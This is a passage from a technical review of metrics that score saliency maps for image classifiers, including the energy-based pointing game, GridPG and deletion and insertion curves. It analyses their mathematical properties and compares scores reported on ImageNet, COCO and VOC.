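Later papers did not all use the same sample. *SS-CAM* (2020) and *Shap-CAM* (2022) both used 2,000 randomly chosen validation images. Wang and colleagues had measured an EPG of 63.7% for Score-CAM on VGG-16, but *Shap-CAM* reports 40.10% for the same method and network. A looser selection of images probably doesn't explain this drop of more than 23 points, because including more large objects should raise the score. The four methods compared in *Shap-CAM* are also within half a point of each other, whereas Score-CAM had originally led Grad-CAM by more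 than 15 points. Differences in how the maps were processed could produce this pattern, but the published figures aren't enough to establish the cause. Whatever the cause, an EPG copied from one paper can't be compared fairly with those in another.

Gairola and colleagues keep the large objects and report ImageNet results separately for boxes below 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the image area. These groups overlap, since every box in the 25% group is also in the other three.

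On VOC and COCO, researchers compute one map for each class present in the photograph. The lake photograph gets one score for "boat", using the boat's box, and one for "person", using the sailor's. Rao and colleagues score every annotated class in each test image, but use only one randomly chosen class per image when training models to raise their EPG.

Bounding boxes are easy to draw, but they include background. The box around a sailing boat contains a lot of sky on both sides of the mast, and the metric counts attribution there as correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that segmentation masks would be more accurate. These masks exist for COCO and for part of the VOC test set.

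Rao and colleagues used the VOC masks for an additional score that they call "on-object EPG". It divides the positive attribution on the object itself by the positive attribution inside the box, and ignores everything outside the box. A high on-object EPG is therefore compatible with a map that lies mostly in the background. If the mask lies within the box, multiplying the two scores gives the share of all positive attribution that falls on the object:

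$$\frac{\text{on object}}{\text{in box}} \times \frac{\text{in box}}{\text{whole image}} = \frac{\text{on object}}{\text{whole image}}$$

For instance, a map with an EPG of 0.75 and an on-object EPG of 0.80 has 60% of its positive attribution on the object.

| Study | Images | Target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | VOC 2007 test set and COCO validation set | Boxes (VOC) or masks (COCO), plus 15 pixels | Hits, averaged over classes |
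| Wang and colleagues | 500 from ImageNet, with one box and an object of at most half the image | Box | EPG |
| *SS-CAM* and *Shap-CAM* | 2,000 random images from ImageNet | Box | EPG |
| Rao and colleagues | VOC 2007 and COCO 2014 | All boxes of the class, with masks for part of VOC | EPG and on-object EPG |
| Gairola and colleagues | ImageNet, VOC 2007 and COCO 2014 | Boxes, or cells of a grid | EPG and GridPG |

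### A uniform map scores the box's share of the image

A map that gives every pixel the same positive value $c$ contains no information about the model or the photograph. Its EPG is nevertheless well above zero. If the image has $N$ pixels and the boxes cover $B$ of them, then

$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{cB}{cN} = \frac{B}{N}$$

The value $c$ cancels, so the score equals the fraction of the image that the boxes cover. In the 100-pixel example, a uniform map scores 0.30. If the box filled 80 pixels, the same map would score 0.80.

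An EPG score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the boxes. A score of 0.50 is five times the uniform score for an object that covers a tenth of the picture, but it is below the uniform score for one that covers 60%. Dividing the score by the box's share of the picture partly corrects for this. The example map, whose EPG is 0.75, has 2.5 times as much of its attribution in the box as a uniform map would. However, the highest possible ratio is $N/B$, so small objects allow much larger ratios than big ones and can dominate an average.

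Wang and colleagues' exclusion rule keeps a uniform map's score at or below 0.50 for every image in their sample, though the score still varies from image to image. Other maps made without using the model, such as a central blob, can score higher than a uniform map because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

### The grid pointing game

The grid pointing game (GridPG) gives every target the same share of the image. A researcher joins several photographs of different classes into a grid and computes a map for each of those classes. The score is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls in the cell showing the explained class:

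$$\mathrm{GridPG} = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{target cell}} A_p^+}{\sum_p A_p^+}$$

This is the EPG formula with the cell in place of the boxes. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) arrange four ImageNet images in a two-by-two grid of 448 by 448 pixels. For each model, they use 500 grids and explain the logit of each of the four classes in a grid, which gives 2,000 maps per attribution method. A uniform map always scores 0.25.

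The grid also changes what counts as an error. If a classifier recognises boats by water, a faithful saliency map loses points on an ordinary photograph for highlighting water outside the boat's bounding box. In a grid, the map loses no points for highlighting that water, because the boat's whole cell counts as the target. Attribution in another cell is more likely to be an error, because that cell comes from an unrelated photograph of a different class, but it can still be correct if that photograph also contains water.

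GridPG uses only positive attribution, so, like the EPG, it is sensitive to where a map has its zero. The two final layers that Gairola and colleagues constructed to give identical predictions are an example, because they differ by a term that contributes attribution to every class's map. For the same image and class, the LRP map has a GridPG of 65.7% with one layer and 11.9% with the other, which is less than half of what a uniform map would get.

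### Adding a constant changes the score but not the ranking

Return to the 100-pixel map with 6 units inside the box and 2 outside, and add 0.08 to every pixel. The 30 pixels in the box gain 2.4 units and the 70 pixels outside gain 5.6. The new EPG is

$$\frac{6 + 2.4}{8 + 8} = \frac{8.4}{16} = 0.525$$

The score has dropped from 0.75 to 0.525, but the pixels are in the same order, so the deletion curve and relevance rank accuracy do not change. The highest-valued pixel is also the same, so a hit in the original pointing game remains a hit.

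For any non-negative map with total energy $T$, adding a constant $c \ge 0$ to each of its $N$ pixels gives

$$\mathrm{EPG}_{\text{new}} = \frac{T \cdot \mathrm{EPG}_{\text{old}} + cN \cdot \frac{B}{N}}{T + cN}$$

The new score is a weighted average of the old score and the uniform score. In the example, the added energy equals the original energy, so the new score is halfway between 0.75 and 0.30. As the constant grows, the EPG approaches 0.30. The same change would raise the score of a map that starts below the uniform score.

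Some attribution methods, like RISE, produce maps with such a constant built in. A pixel with no influence on the classifier is still visible in many of the random masks that RISE averages, so it receives roughly the average class score rather than zero.

This probably explains a result that Danese and colleagues report on Real-IAD, a collection of industrial photographs with outlined defects. They used the AUROC, which is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one, to measure how well each map ranks defect pixels above other pixels. RISE reached 0.959, but its EPG was only 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a random map. Occlusion, which hides one region at a time and records the drop in the score, had a lower AUROC of 0.823 but an EPG almost ten times as high, at 0.298. Hiding an irrelevant region causes no drop, so Occlusion gives that region a value close to zero. On deletion, where lower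 is better, RISE scored 0.793 and Occlusion 0.818. The low EPG of D-RISE in *G-CAME* may partly have the same cause, in which case it is weaker evidence about where the map points than it seems.

Min-max normalisation, a common step before displaying a map, can add or remove a constant without anyone intending it. It rescales the values to run from 0 to 1:

$$A'_p = \frac{A_p - \min A}{\max A - \min A}$$

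The division doesn't change the EPG, but the subtraction can. If the lowest value is zero, as in most Grad-CAM maps, the subtraction has no effect. If the lowest value is negative, subtracting it raises every pixel, so pixels that had no attribution become positive. Suppose the example map also had a single pixel of −0.08 outside the box. Clipping would leave the EPG at 0.75, but min-max normalisation would lower it to about 0.53, making the map look much less focused.

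If the lowest value is positive, normalisation has the opposite effect. It removes the constant, so the shifted map's score returns from 0.525 to 0.75 if the map's lowest value was zero before the shift. Applying min-max normalisation to all methods therefore does not make the comparison fair, because it can lower the score of a signed map and raise that of a RISE map. Rao and colleagues normalise maps for some of their training objectives by dividing by the largest absolute value, which keeps zero at zero and does not change the EPG.

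Smoothing changes both the values and the ranking, so it affects the EPG and the deletion curve. It spreads attribution across the edges of the box, and when a map is concentrated inside a small box, the box usually loses more attribution than it gains. With signed maps, the order of smoothing and clipping can matter more than the amount of blur. Suppose a map has 6 units inside the box, while the 70 pixels outside alternate between +0.1 and −0.1. Clipping the negative values first leaves 3.5 units of noise outside the box and gives an EPG of 6/9.5, or 0.63. Smoothing first makes neighbouring positive and negative values cancel, so the EPG is close to 1, apart from the effect of any attribution that the blur carries out of the box.

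Thresholding, which sets all values below some cut-off to zero, can raise or lower the EPG. Suppose the 6 units inside the box consist of 30 pixels at 0.2 each, and the cut-off is half of the map's highest value. If the 2 units outside are spread evenly over 70 pixels, each has about 0.03. The cut-off is 0.1, so all the outside pixels are set to zero and the EPG rises from 0.75 to 1. If the 2 units are instead concentrated in two pixels of 1 each, the cut-off is 0.5, so the entire box is set to zero and the EPG falls from 0.75 to 0. In both cases the pixels above the cut-off keep their order, so the deletion curve stays the same until they have all been removed. It can change after that, because the remaining pixels are now tied at zero.

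## What can be proved about the two scores

Some properties of deletion and the EPG follow from their formulas alone. The easiest model to analyse is a linear one, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Even though we know exactly how this model works, which map scores best on the deletion test still depends on what replaces the removed pixels.

### A linear model has no single best map

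Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied the model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the score by $w_i x_i$, whichever other pixels are already gone. If the test removes $d$ pixels in the order $u_1, \dots, u_d$, the scores after each removal add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x^{(k)}) = d\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d} (d-i+1)\, w_{u_i} x_{u_i}$$

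The first pixel removed lowers all $d$ of these scores, the next lowers $d-1$, and the last lowers only one. The area is therefore smallest when the pixels are removed in descending order of $w_i x_i$.

Four attribution methods produce exactly this order. Input×Gradient gives each pixel the value $w_i x_i$, and so do Occlusion and Integrated Gradients when their reference image is all zeros. RISE gives $\tfrac{1}{2} w_i x_i$ plus a constant, $b + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j x_j$, which is the same for every pixel and so doesn't change the order.

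Saliency, the plain gradient of the output, gives pixel $i$ the value $w_i$. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, which makes no difference in a linear model. Neither method uses the pixel's own value, so both can rank the pixels in a worse order.

Suppose two pixels have weights 1 and 3 and values 0.9 and 0.2, and $b = 0$. The intact score is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. Input×Gradient ranks pixel 1 first because 0.9 is more than 0.6. Deleting the pixels in that order lowers the score to 0.6 and then 0, which gives an area of 0.675. Saliency ranks pixel 2 first because its weight is larger, so the score falls to 0.9 and then 0, and the area is 0.825.

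Picard and colleagues also considered a test that adds random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to the selected pixels. They state that Saliency and SmoothGrad are now optimal, but their proof contains a sign error. The noise averages ½, so adding it to pixel $i$ changes the expected score by $+w_i/2$. Disturbing the pixels with the largest weights first makes the score rise as early as possible, which gives the largest area instead of the smallest. Saliency would be optimal if the test subtracted the noise:

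| Change to the pixel | Expected area, pixel 1 first | Expected area, pixel 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| Noise added | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Noise subtracted | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With noise that averages zero, every order has the same expected area.

The main point of the argument still holds despite the error. The best order depends only on the weights under added noise, but it also depends on the pixel values under zero replacement. If pixel 1 had a value of 0.5 instead of 0.9, its contribution would drop below pixel 2's. This would reverse the best order under zero replacement but not under added noise.

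More generally, replacing pixel $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, and the best order sorts the pixels by this drop. Integrated Gradients with $r$ as its reference image returns these same numbers, so it is optimal for a linear model whenever the test uses that image for its replacement values. This advantage is unrelated to how well the method explains the model. Overwriting pixels with uniform noise, rather than adding noise to them, gives an expected drop of $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$, which in general favours neither Saliency nor Input×Gradient with a black reference.

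Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of methods also changes with the replacement value in trained networks, where out-of-distribution images might be the cause. Such images can't explain the disagreement in a linear model, which applies the same rule to every image. The weight $w_i$ correctly gives the sensitivity of the output to pixel $i$, and $w_i x_i$ correctly gives how much the output would drop if the pixel were black. The replacement value determines which of the two gets the better score.

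The result for a fixed replacement value extends beyond linear models. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, proved that the same order is optimal for insertion when the output is any strictly increasing function of a sum of separate pixel effects. The same reasoning applies to deletion, because removing the largest contributions first makes the sum, and therefore the output, as low as possible at every step. This covers a linear model with a sigmoid output, but generally not a softmax over three or more classes, because a softmax probability depends on several sums.

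The deletion score can also vary greatly with what replaces the deleted pixels. Using the same map and network on one photograph of an albatross, Hama and colleagues measured a deletion AUC of 0.270 with black pixels, 0.366 with white, 0.663 with the mean colour and 0.981 with blur.

### Redundant and joint evidence

In a neural network, the effect of removing a region usually depends on what else is still visible. In the hull-and-sail example, two maps could tie on one test and differ on the other. This is easier to analyse with scores of 0 and 1. If an image is divided into four equal regions, A to D, one map might rank them A, B, C, D and another A, C, D, B.

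If either A or B is enough for a score of 1, the maps tie on insertion and only deletion separates them. If the classifier needs both regions, the reverse holds:

| Classifier | Order of regions | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | A, B, C, D | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| A or B is enough | A, C, D, B | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |
| A or B is enough | Random, on average | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
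| Both are needed | A, B, C, D | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Both are needed | A, C, D, B | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Both are needed | Random, on average | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Hama and colleagues derived a formula that explains the pattern for any number of regions. Let $g(v)$ be the score when only the regions in the set $v$ are visible. The effect that belongs to a set $u$ as a whole is

$$\Delta_u = \sum_{v \subseteq u} (-1)^{|u|-|v|}\, g(v)$$

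For a single region A, $\Delta_A$ is the change in score when A appears alone on the empty image. For a pair, $\Delta_{AB}$ is the change when both regions appear together, minus the sum of their separate effects. When either region is enough, $\Delta_A = \Delta_B = 1$ and $\Delta_{AB} = -1$, because adding the second region doesn't change the score. When both are needed, $\Delta_A = \Delta_B = 0$ and $\Delta_{AB} = 1$.

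Write $\text{first}(u)$ and $\text{last}(u)$ for the positions in the ranking of the first and last members of $u$. The $n+1$ scores recorded along each curve then add up to

$$\text{insertion} = \sum_u \big(n + 1 - \text{last}(u)\big)\Delta_u, \qquad \text{deletion} = \sum_u \text{first}(u)\,\Delta_u$$

where the empty set counts at all $n+1$ points. A joint effect appears under insertion only when the last of its regions returns, and it disappears under deletion as soon as the first of them goes.

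In the example where A or B is enough, moving B from second to fourth place increases the deletion area but leaves the insertion area unchanged. Under insertion, B's own effect counts at one point instead of three, and the negative joint effect shrinks by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. Under deletion, B's own effect counts at four points instead of two. The joint effect still ends when A is deleted, so it does not offset this increase.

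The table's random rows come from the same analysis. A random deletion order has an expected deletion area of 0.71 when either region is enough and 0.29 when both are needed. The best possible map of the redundant classifier (0.375) therefore has a worse deletion score than a random map of the classifier that needs both regions. Deletion areas can't show which of two classifiers has the more faithful maps unless each area is compared with a control on the same classifier.

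Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area removes this problem for random maps. Hama and colleagues proved that the expected difference is zero under a random order, whatever the joint effects, as long as both tests use the same replacement image. Over a full run this difference is the ABPC, so random rankings average zero on it. In the example, the difference also separates the two maps for both classifiers, which neither test does alone.

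The Shapley value, a common way to divide credit fairly, is a region's average contribution over all orders in which the regions could appear. Ranking regions by it does not always give the best curve either. In an example adapted from Hama and colleagues, three regions have separate effects of 3, 2 and 1, but an overlap between regions 1 and 2 lowers their combined effect by 1.5. The Shapley values split this reduction equally between the two regions, giving 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the regions in that order gives scores of 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Inserting region 3 before region 2 gives 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, and so a larger area under the curve, because region 2 mostly repeats what region 1 already contributed.

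Under deletion, the Shapley order gives 4.5, 3, 1 and 0, while the swapped order gives 4.5, 3, 2 and 0, so the Shapley order is better. The two tests therefore rank the two maps in opposite orders, although they use the same model, image and replacement value.

### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

Reversals of this kind also occur among other measures of faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a single example in which three published criteria reverse one another's rankings. All three can be stated for a model with a few input features:

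- Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the selected features remain, and a small drop is good.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected features disappear, and a large drop is good.
- Explanation infidelity is the average squared error when the attribution values serve as predictions of how much the score changes. A small error is good.

The example has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. The table shows three explanations, each selecting its two highest-valued features. The last two columns, which are not in the original example, apply deletion and insertion to the same scores divided by 20.

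| Attribution values | Score with only the top two | Score without the top two | Infidelity | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 7 | 5 | 25.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 6 | 1 | 28 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The first row's explanation is best on infidelity, the second row's on sufficiency, and the third row's on comprehensiveness. Restoring a feature never lowers the score here, so the reversals don't depend on an unusual model. The first row also has the best deletion AUC, even though its top two features are the worst choice by both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Removing feature 1 immediately drops the score from 20 to 8, and this early fall outweighs the later steps.

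Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight criteria in a common form, which separates the altered inputs, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the way to combine the results. They included AOPC and insertion AUC but not deletion AUC, which fits the same form. A researcher who uses deletion AUC makes these choices:

- The map counts as a ranking, so its values make no prediction about the size of any change. Infidelity treats them as exactly such a prediction.
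- The altered images lack the top $k$ regions, for every $k$ from zero to $n$. These are only $n+1$ of the $2^n$ possible combinations, or 5 of 16 with four regions. The test never removes the second region while keeping the first.
- Only a falling score counts in the map's favour. PGI, another of the eight criteria, counts a change in either direction.
- All steps have equal weight. Comprehensiveness instead looks at one selection of a chosen size.
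- A particular replacement value stands for "absent".

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" does not settle such choices, because faithfulness is a kind of accuracy and only a definite claim can be accurate. A highlighted hull might mean that the classifier would fail without the hull, or that the hull is enough for the label. When the hull and sail are redundant, only the second claim is true. On this view, conflicting criteria can be correct tests of different claims, and the choice between them should depend on the purpose of the explanation.

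They illustrate this with the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. By law, the notices must give the principal reasons for the decision, which narrows down what lenders have to claim in an explanation. Someone who publishes a heatmap for a picture of a boat usually has no such rule to follow and rarely says what they are claiming with it.

The argument does not cover every disagreement, because criteria can also differ when one of them measures its target badly. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement value may be either a difference in meaning or a measurement problem. For photographs, it often seems more natural to call it a measurement problem. A reader who wants to know whether the classifier needs the hull has no particular interest in whether the hull was greyed out or blurred. If greying rather than blurring changes the ranking of two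 maps, the reader cannot use the test to answer that question.

### The EPG formula does not contain the model

The deletion test runs the classifier at every step, but the EPG depends only on the map $A$ and the box mask $M$. The same map would therefore get the same score whether it came from a well-trained network, a network with random weights or no network at all. Any map whose positive values all lie inside the box has an EPG of 1 for every classifier. For example, colouring in the box by hand gives an EPG of 1 even for a classifier that recognises boats by the water.

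A high EPG can therefore support a claim of faithfulness only with an additional assumption about the classifier: its positive evidence for the class must lie inside the box. Suppose a perfectly faithful map $T$ existed. If we rescale the positive values of $A$ and $T$ so that each set sums to 1, and call the results $a$ and $t$, then

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_p |a_p - t_p| \;\ge\; \big|\mathrm{EPG}(A) - \mathrm{EPG}(T)\big|$$

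The left side is the share of attribution that must move to turn one map into the other. The right side is the share that must move into or out of the box to make the two maps' totals there equal, so the left side is at least as large.

If all the classifier's positive evidence lies inside the box, $\mathrm{EPG}(T) = 1$, and a map with an EPG of 0.30 has at least 70% of its attribution in the wrong place. But an EPG of 1 does not prove that the map is correct, because the classifier might use only the hull while the map highlights only the sail, and both lie inside the box. If 40% of the evidence lies inside the box, a map with an EPG of 1 has at least 60% of its attribution in the wrong place.

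Even when the assumption holds, a high score is informative only if an unfaithful map would probably have scored lower. This condition fails for a method that highlights prominent objects regardless of what the classifier computes. Neither the assumption nor this condition can be checked from the EPG itself.

Gairola and colleagues nevertheless count the EPG among tests of "correctness", their term for faithfulness. They count GridPG as one because a grid of unrelated photographs approximates a known answer, and they include the EPG as the more general test. But that reasoning doesn't apply to the EPG, because the known answer comes from the grid, and an ordinary photograph provides no such answer. GridPG's target region is better justified, but its formula doesn't contain the model either.

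### Two heads with the same predictions and different maps

The two final layers that Gairola and colleagues constructed, whose LRP maps have GridPG scores of 65.7% and 11.9%, show what can happen when a score ignores the model's predictions. A final layer of this kind, or head, receives a vector of features $a$ from the rest of the network and computes one logit per class, $y_k = w_k^{\top} a$. Add the same vector $v$ to the weights of every class. Each logit then grows by $\delta = v^{\top} a$, and the softmax becomes

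$$\frac{\exp(y_c + \delta)}{\sum_k \exp(y_k + \delta)} = \frac{\exp(\delta)\exp(y_c)}{\exp(\delta)\sum_k \exp(y_k)} = \frac{\exp(y_c)}{\sum_k \exp(y_k)}$$

The shift $\delta$ varies from image to image but not from class to class, so it cancels every time.

The maps of the two heads differ because their logits do. For LRP and several other methods, the map of a logit is a weighted sum of the maps of the individual features. Changing the weights turns the map $A_c$ into $A_c + D$, where $D$ is the map of $\delta$ and the same for every class. If a map has no negative values and totals 6 in the target cell of a two-by-two grid and 1 in each of the other cells, its GridPG is 6/9, or 67%. If $D$ then takes 5 away from the target cell and adds 2 to each of the others, and no pixel becomes negative, the GridPG drops to 1/10, or 10%.

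*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows how to exploit this freedom. Its proof of concept makes the shift depend strongly on the features in one corner of the last feature map. This radically changes the Grad-CAM heatmap and leaves the softmax outputs unchanged.

An attribution method can correctly return different maps for the two logits, because they are different functions of the image. Under LRP's conservation rule, one map should sum to $y_c$ and the other to $y_c + \delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a method that returned the same map for both would break the rule for at least one of them.

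The problem is partly due to the metric. GridPG correctly measures where each map's positive values lie, but clipping negative values assumes that zero means "no evidence", and the shift moves that zero point by a different amount at each pixel. Deletion is less affected if it records softmax probabilities, because both heads then give every altered image the same score, so any fixed pixel ranking has the same curve under both. The two LRP maps may still rank the pixels differently, but the curves then show which ranking fits the shared predictions better. Deletion loses this advantage if it records logits.

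The larger fault is the choice to explain a single logit of a softmax model. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes from the same shift that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". Differences between logits do have a meaning, since $\delta$ cancels in $y_c - y_k$, and a map of that difference is the same for both heads if the method is linear in the head's weights. The gradient of the probability is also unaffected:

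$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

Adding $\partial\delta/\partial x$ to every logit's gradient doesn't change the gradients of the probabilities, because the probabilities sum to one. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) gives this as a reason to use probabilities. One drawback of probabilities is that their gradients are close to zero everywhere when the classifier is almost certain. Another is that a map of the "boat" probability includes evidence about the other classes, so the sailor can count against "boat" merely by supporting "person".

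A sigmoid model does not have this ambiguity, because two heads with the same sigmoid outputs must have the same logits. Gairola and colleagues suggest that the shift explains why their heads trained with cross-entropy localised less well than those trained with binary cross-entropy.

The construction proves that badly shifted heads exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - t_k$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent on a linear head does not change the average of the class weight vectors. With many classes and small random initial weights, that average is usually close to zero. Each logit then approximately equals its difference from the average logit, and no shift can change that difference. Other optimisers may behave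 differently, but the shift is probably not the whole reason for the gap between the two kinds of head.

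## Reported scores on ImageNet, COCO and VOC, and how well they agree

Deletion AUC and the EPG both became known through papers that proposed a new attribution method, and in each paper the new method won.

### The original tables

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three other methods on the ImageNet validation set. Low deletion scores and high insertion scores are good.

| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
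|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

All four columns rank the methods in the same order, so deletion and insertion look almost interchangeable here. But these methods all score regions of the image rather than individual pixels. The sliding window, for example, is a form of Occlusion.

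Wang and colleagues reported the EPG of eight methods on VGG-16, using their 500 ImageNet images with small or medium-sized objects:

| Method | EPG |
|---|---|
| RISE | 36.3% |
| Plain gradient | 41.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 42.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 44.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1% |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 49.3% |
| Mask (searches for a small region whose removal lowers the score) | 56.1% |
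| Score-CAM | 63.7% |

RISE, which had won every column of its own table, came last. The constant built into its maps probably explains part of this.

Adding such a constant does not change the result of the original pointing game. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) reported in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* that RISE did well at pointing but worse at deletion. Their method, I-GOS, searches directly for a mask that lowers the class score, which is close to what the deletion test measures. RISE's rank therefore depends on which methods it is compared with, as well as on which score is used.

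### Changing only the final layer

Gairola and colleagues used the scores to compare classifiers instead of attribution methods. They froze a trained network and trained two heads on top of it, one with cross-entropy and one with binary cross-entropy. The frozen part, called the backbone, came from ordinary supervised training, from methods that learn from unlabelled images (MoCo, BYOL and DINO), or from CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The head contains less than a tenth of the parameters, and the choice of loss changed ImageNet accuracy by little more than a percentage point. GridPG changed far more. On supervised backbones the scores were:

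| Backbone | Attribution method | GridPG, cross-entropy | GridPG, binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos ResNet-50 | B-cos | 15% | 87% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 24% | 86% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Input×Gradient | 15% | 65% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 14% | 72% |
| ResNet-50 | LRP | 9% | 32% |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 14% | 28% |
| ResNet-50 | Input×Gradient | 10% | 18% |
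| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 16% | 42% |

The paper's grids contain nine images, so a uniform map scores 11%. Two of the cross-entropy scores are below that level.

The backbones trained without labels mostly show the same pattern. With LRP on a conventional DINO backbone, for instance, the GridPG score rose from 52% to 92%. The exceptions are Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM, which improved consistently only on B-cos backbones. Gairola and colleagues attribute the Input×Gradient result to noisy gradients and the Grad-CAM result to a tendency of models trained without labels to focus on the background.

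Each model had its own grids, built from images that it classified correctly and most confidently, so the two heads may have been tested on different grids. Different images could account for a few percentage points, but hardly for a rise from 15% to 87%.

The EPG score also improved on B-cos backbones in 11 of 12 combinations of backbone and attribution method, all except Grad-CAM on DINO. On conventional backbones it improved in 9 of 12, and the exceptions were again Grad-CAM maps. Gairola and colleagues compared the two losses only on ImageNet, because they trained all their VOC and COCO heads with binary cross-entropy.

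On vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, switching from cross-entropy to binary cross-entropy brought only small gains in EPG. The published scores allow 36 comparisons, across three attribution methods, three backbones and four ranges of box size. Binary cross-entropy scored higher in 31 of them, cross-entropy in four, and one was a tie. No gain exceeded 2.3 points. For CGW1, a method that traces relevance back through the transformer's attention layers, binary cross-entropy added 15.7 points of GridPG on the supervised backbone but only 1.1 points of EPG.

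The content of the images probably explains the difference. A map that highlights every object regardless of class loses most of its points in a grid, where eight of the nine cells don't contain the target class. An ordinary ImageNet photograph often shows one main object, so the same map loses little.

The two localisation scores can move in opposite directions. When Gairola and colleagues replaced the single-layer head with a conventional head of two or three layers, the EPG on COCO generally rose, but GridPG on ImageNet fell in several cases. With B-cos layers in the head, both scores usually rose. Because the datasets differ, the disagreement can't be attributed to the scores alone, but an improvement in one kind of localisation may not extend to the other.

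### Small boxes and large boxes

The transformer results also show how strongly the EPG depends on the size of the object. These are the scores with cross-entropy heads on a transformer called ViT-B/16:

| Backbone | Method | Boxes under 25% of the image | Under 50% | Under 75% | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | CGW1 | 26.4% | 42.8% | 53.7% | 71.0% |
| Supervised | Rollout | 28.6% | 42.8% | 53.1% | 70.5% |
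| Supervised | CausalX | 14.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 61.2% |
| DINO | CGW1 | 40.2% | 51.4% | 61.5% | 77.5% |
| DINO | Rollout | 41.1% | 53.3% | 61.1% | 76.8% |
| DINO | CausalX | 14.5% | 28.4% | 42.3% | 62.2% |

For CGW1 on the supervised backbone, adding images with larger boxes raises the mean by 44.6 points, from 26.4% to 71.0%, with the same model and attribution method. Changing the loss added at most 1.8 points in any column of that row. The columns overlap, so images whose box covers more than three quarters of the picture must average above 71.0%.

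An average over all box sizes can hide a method's poor performance on small boxes. CausalX, which estimates a region's importance by intervening on the input, scores 61.2% overall on the supervised backbone but only 14.6% on small boxes. A uniform map would score the average share of the image that those boxes cover, which is somewhere below 25%, so CausalX may be no better than uniform on these images. The overall average can also understate differences between methods. On the DINO backbone, CGW1 leads CausalX by 25.7 points on small boxes but by only 15.3 points overall.

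The ranking of methods can depend on box size. Rollout does better than CGW1 on small boxes but worse when boxes of all sizes are included. This holds for all three backbones and both losses, although some of the gaps are under a point.

Another oddity is that Rollout's EPG differs between the two heads by up to 1.5 points. As Gairola and colleagues describe it, Rollout multiplies together the attention matrices of the frozen transformer backbone, so its map should not depend on the head or the class. Perhaps their version does use the head, or perhaps the two runs covered different images. If the images differed, gains of one or two points for the other transformer methods could also arise without any improvement in the maps.

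If Rollout's maps are the same for every class, its high EPG also shows that the score is a weak test of class-specificity on ImageNet. A map that is identical for "boat" and "person" would still score well on photographs that mostly contain one object.

### Training a classifier to raise its EPG

A classifier trained on VOC or COCO may use one object as evidence for another. Rao and colleagues tried to discourage this by adding the EPG to the training loss:

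$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = -\mathrm{EPG}$$

The first term is binary cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the localisation term. The EPG is differentiable when the attribution method is, so gradient descent on this "Energy loss" can adjust the network's weights to move positive attribution into the box.

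Rao and colleagues compared it with three older localisation losses. One of these, the L1 loss, penalises the difference between the map and the box mask at every pixel, which pushes the map to fill the whole box. They trained each combination with three values of $\lambda$ and kept the models that no other model beat on the EPG, IoU and F1 together. F1 measures classification performance by combining precision and recall.

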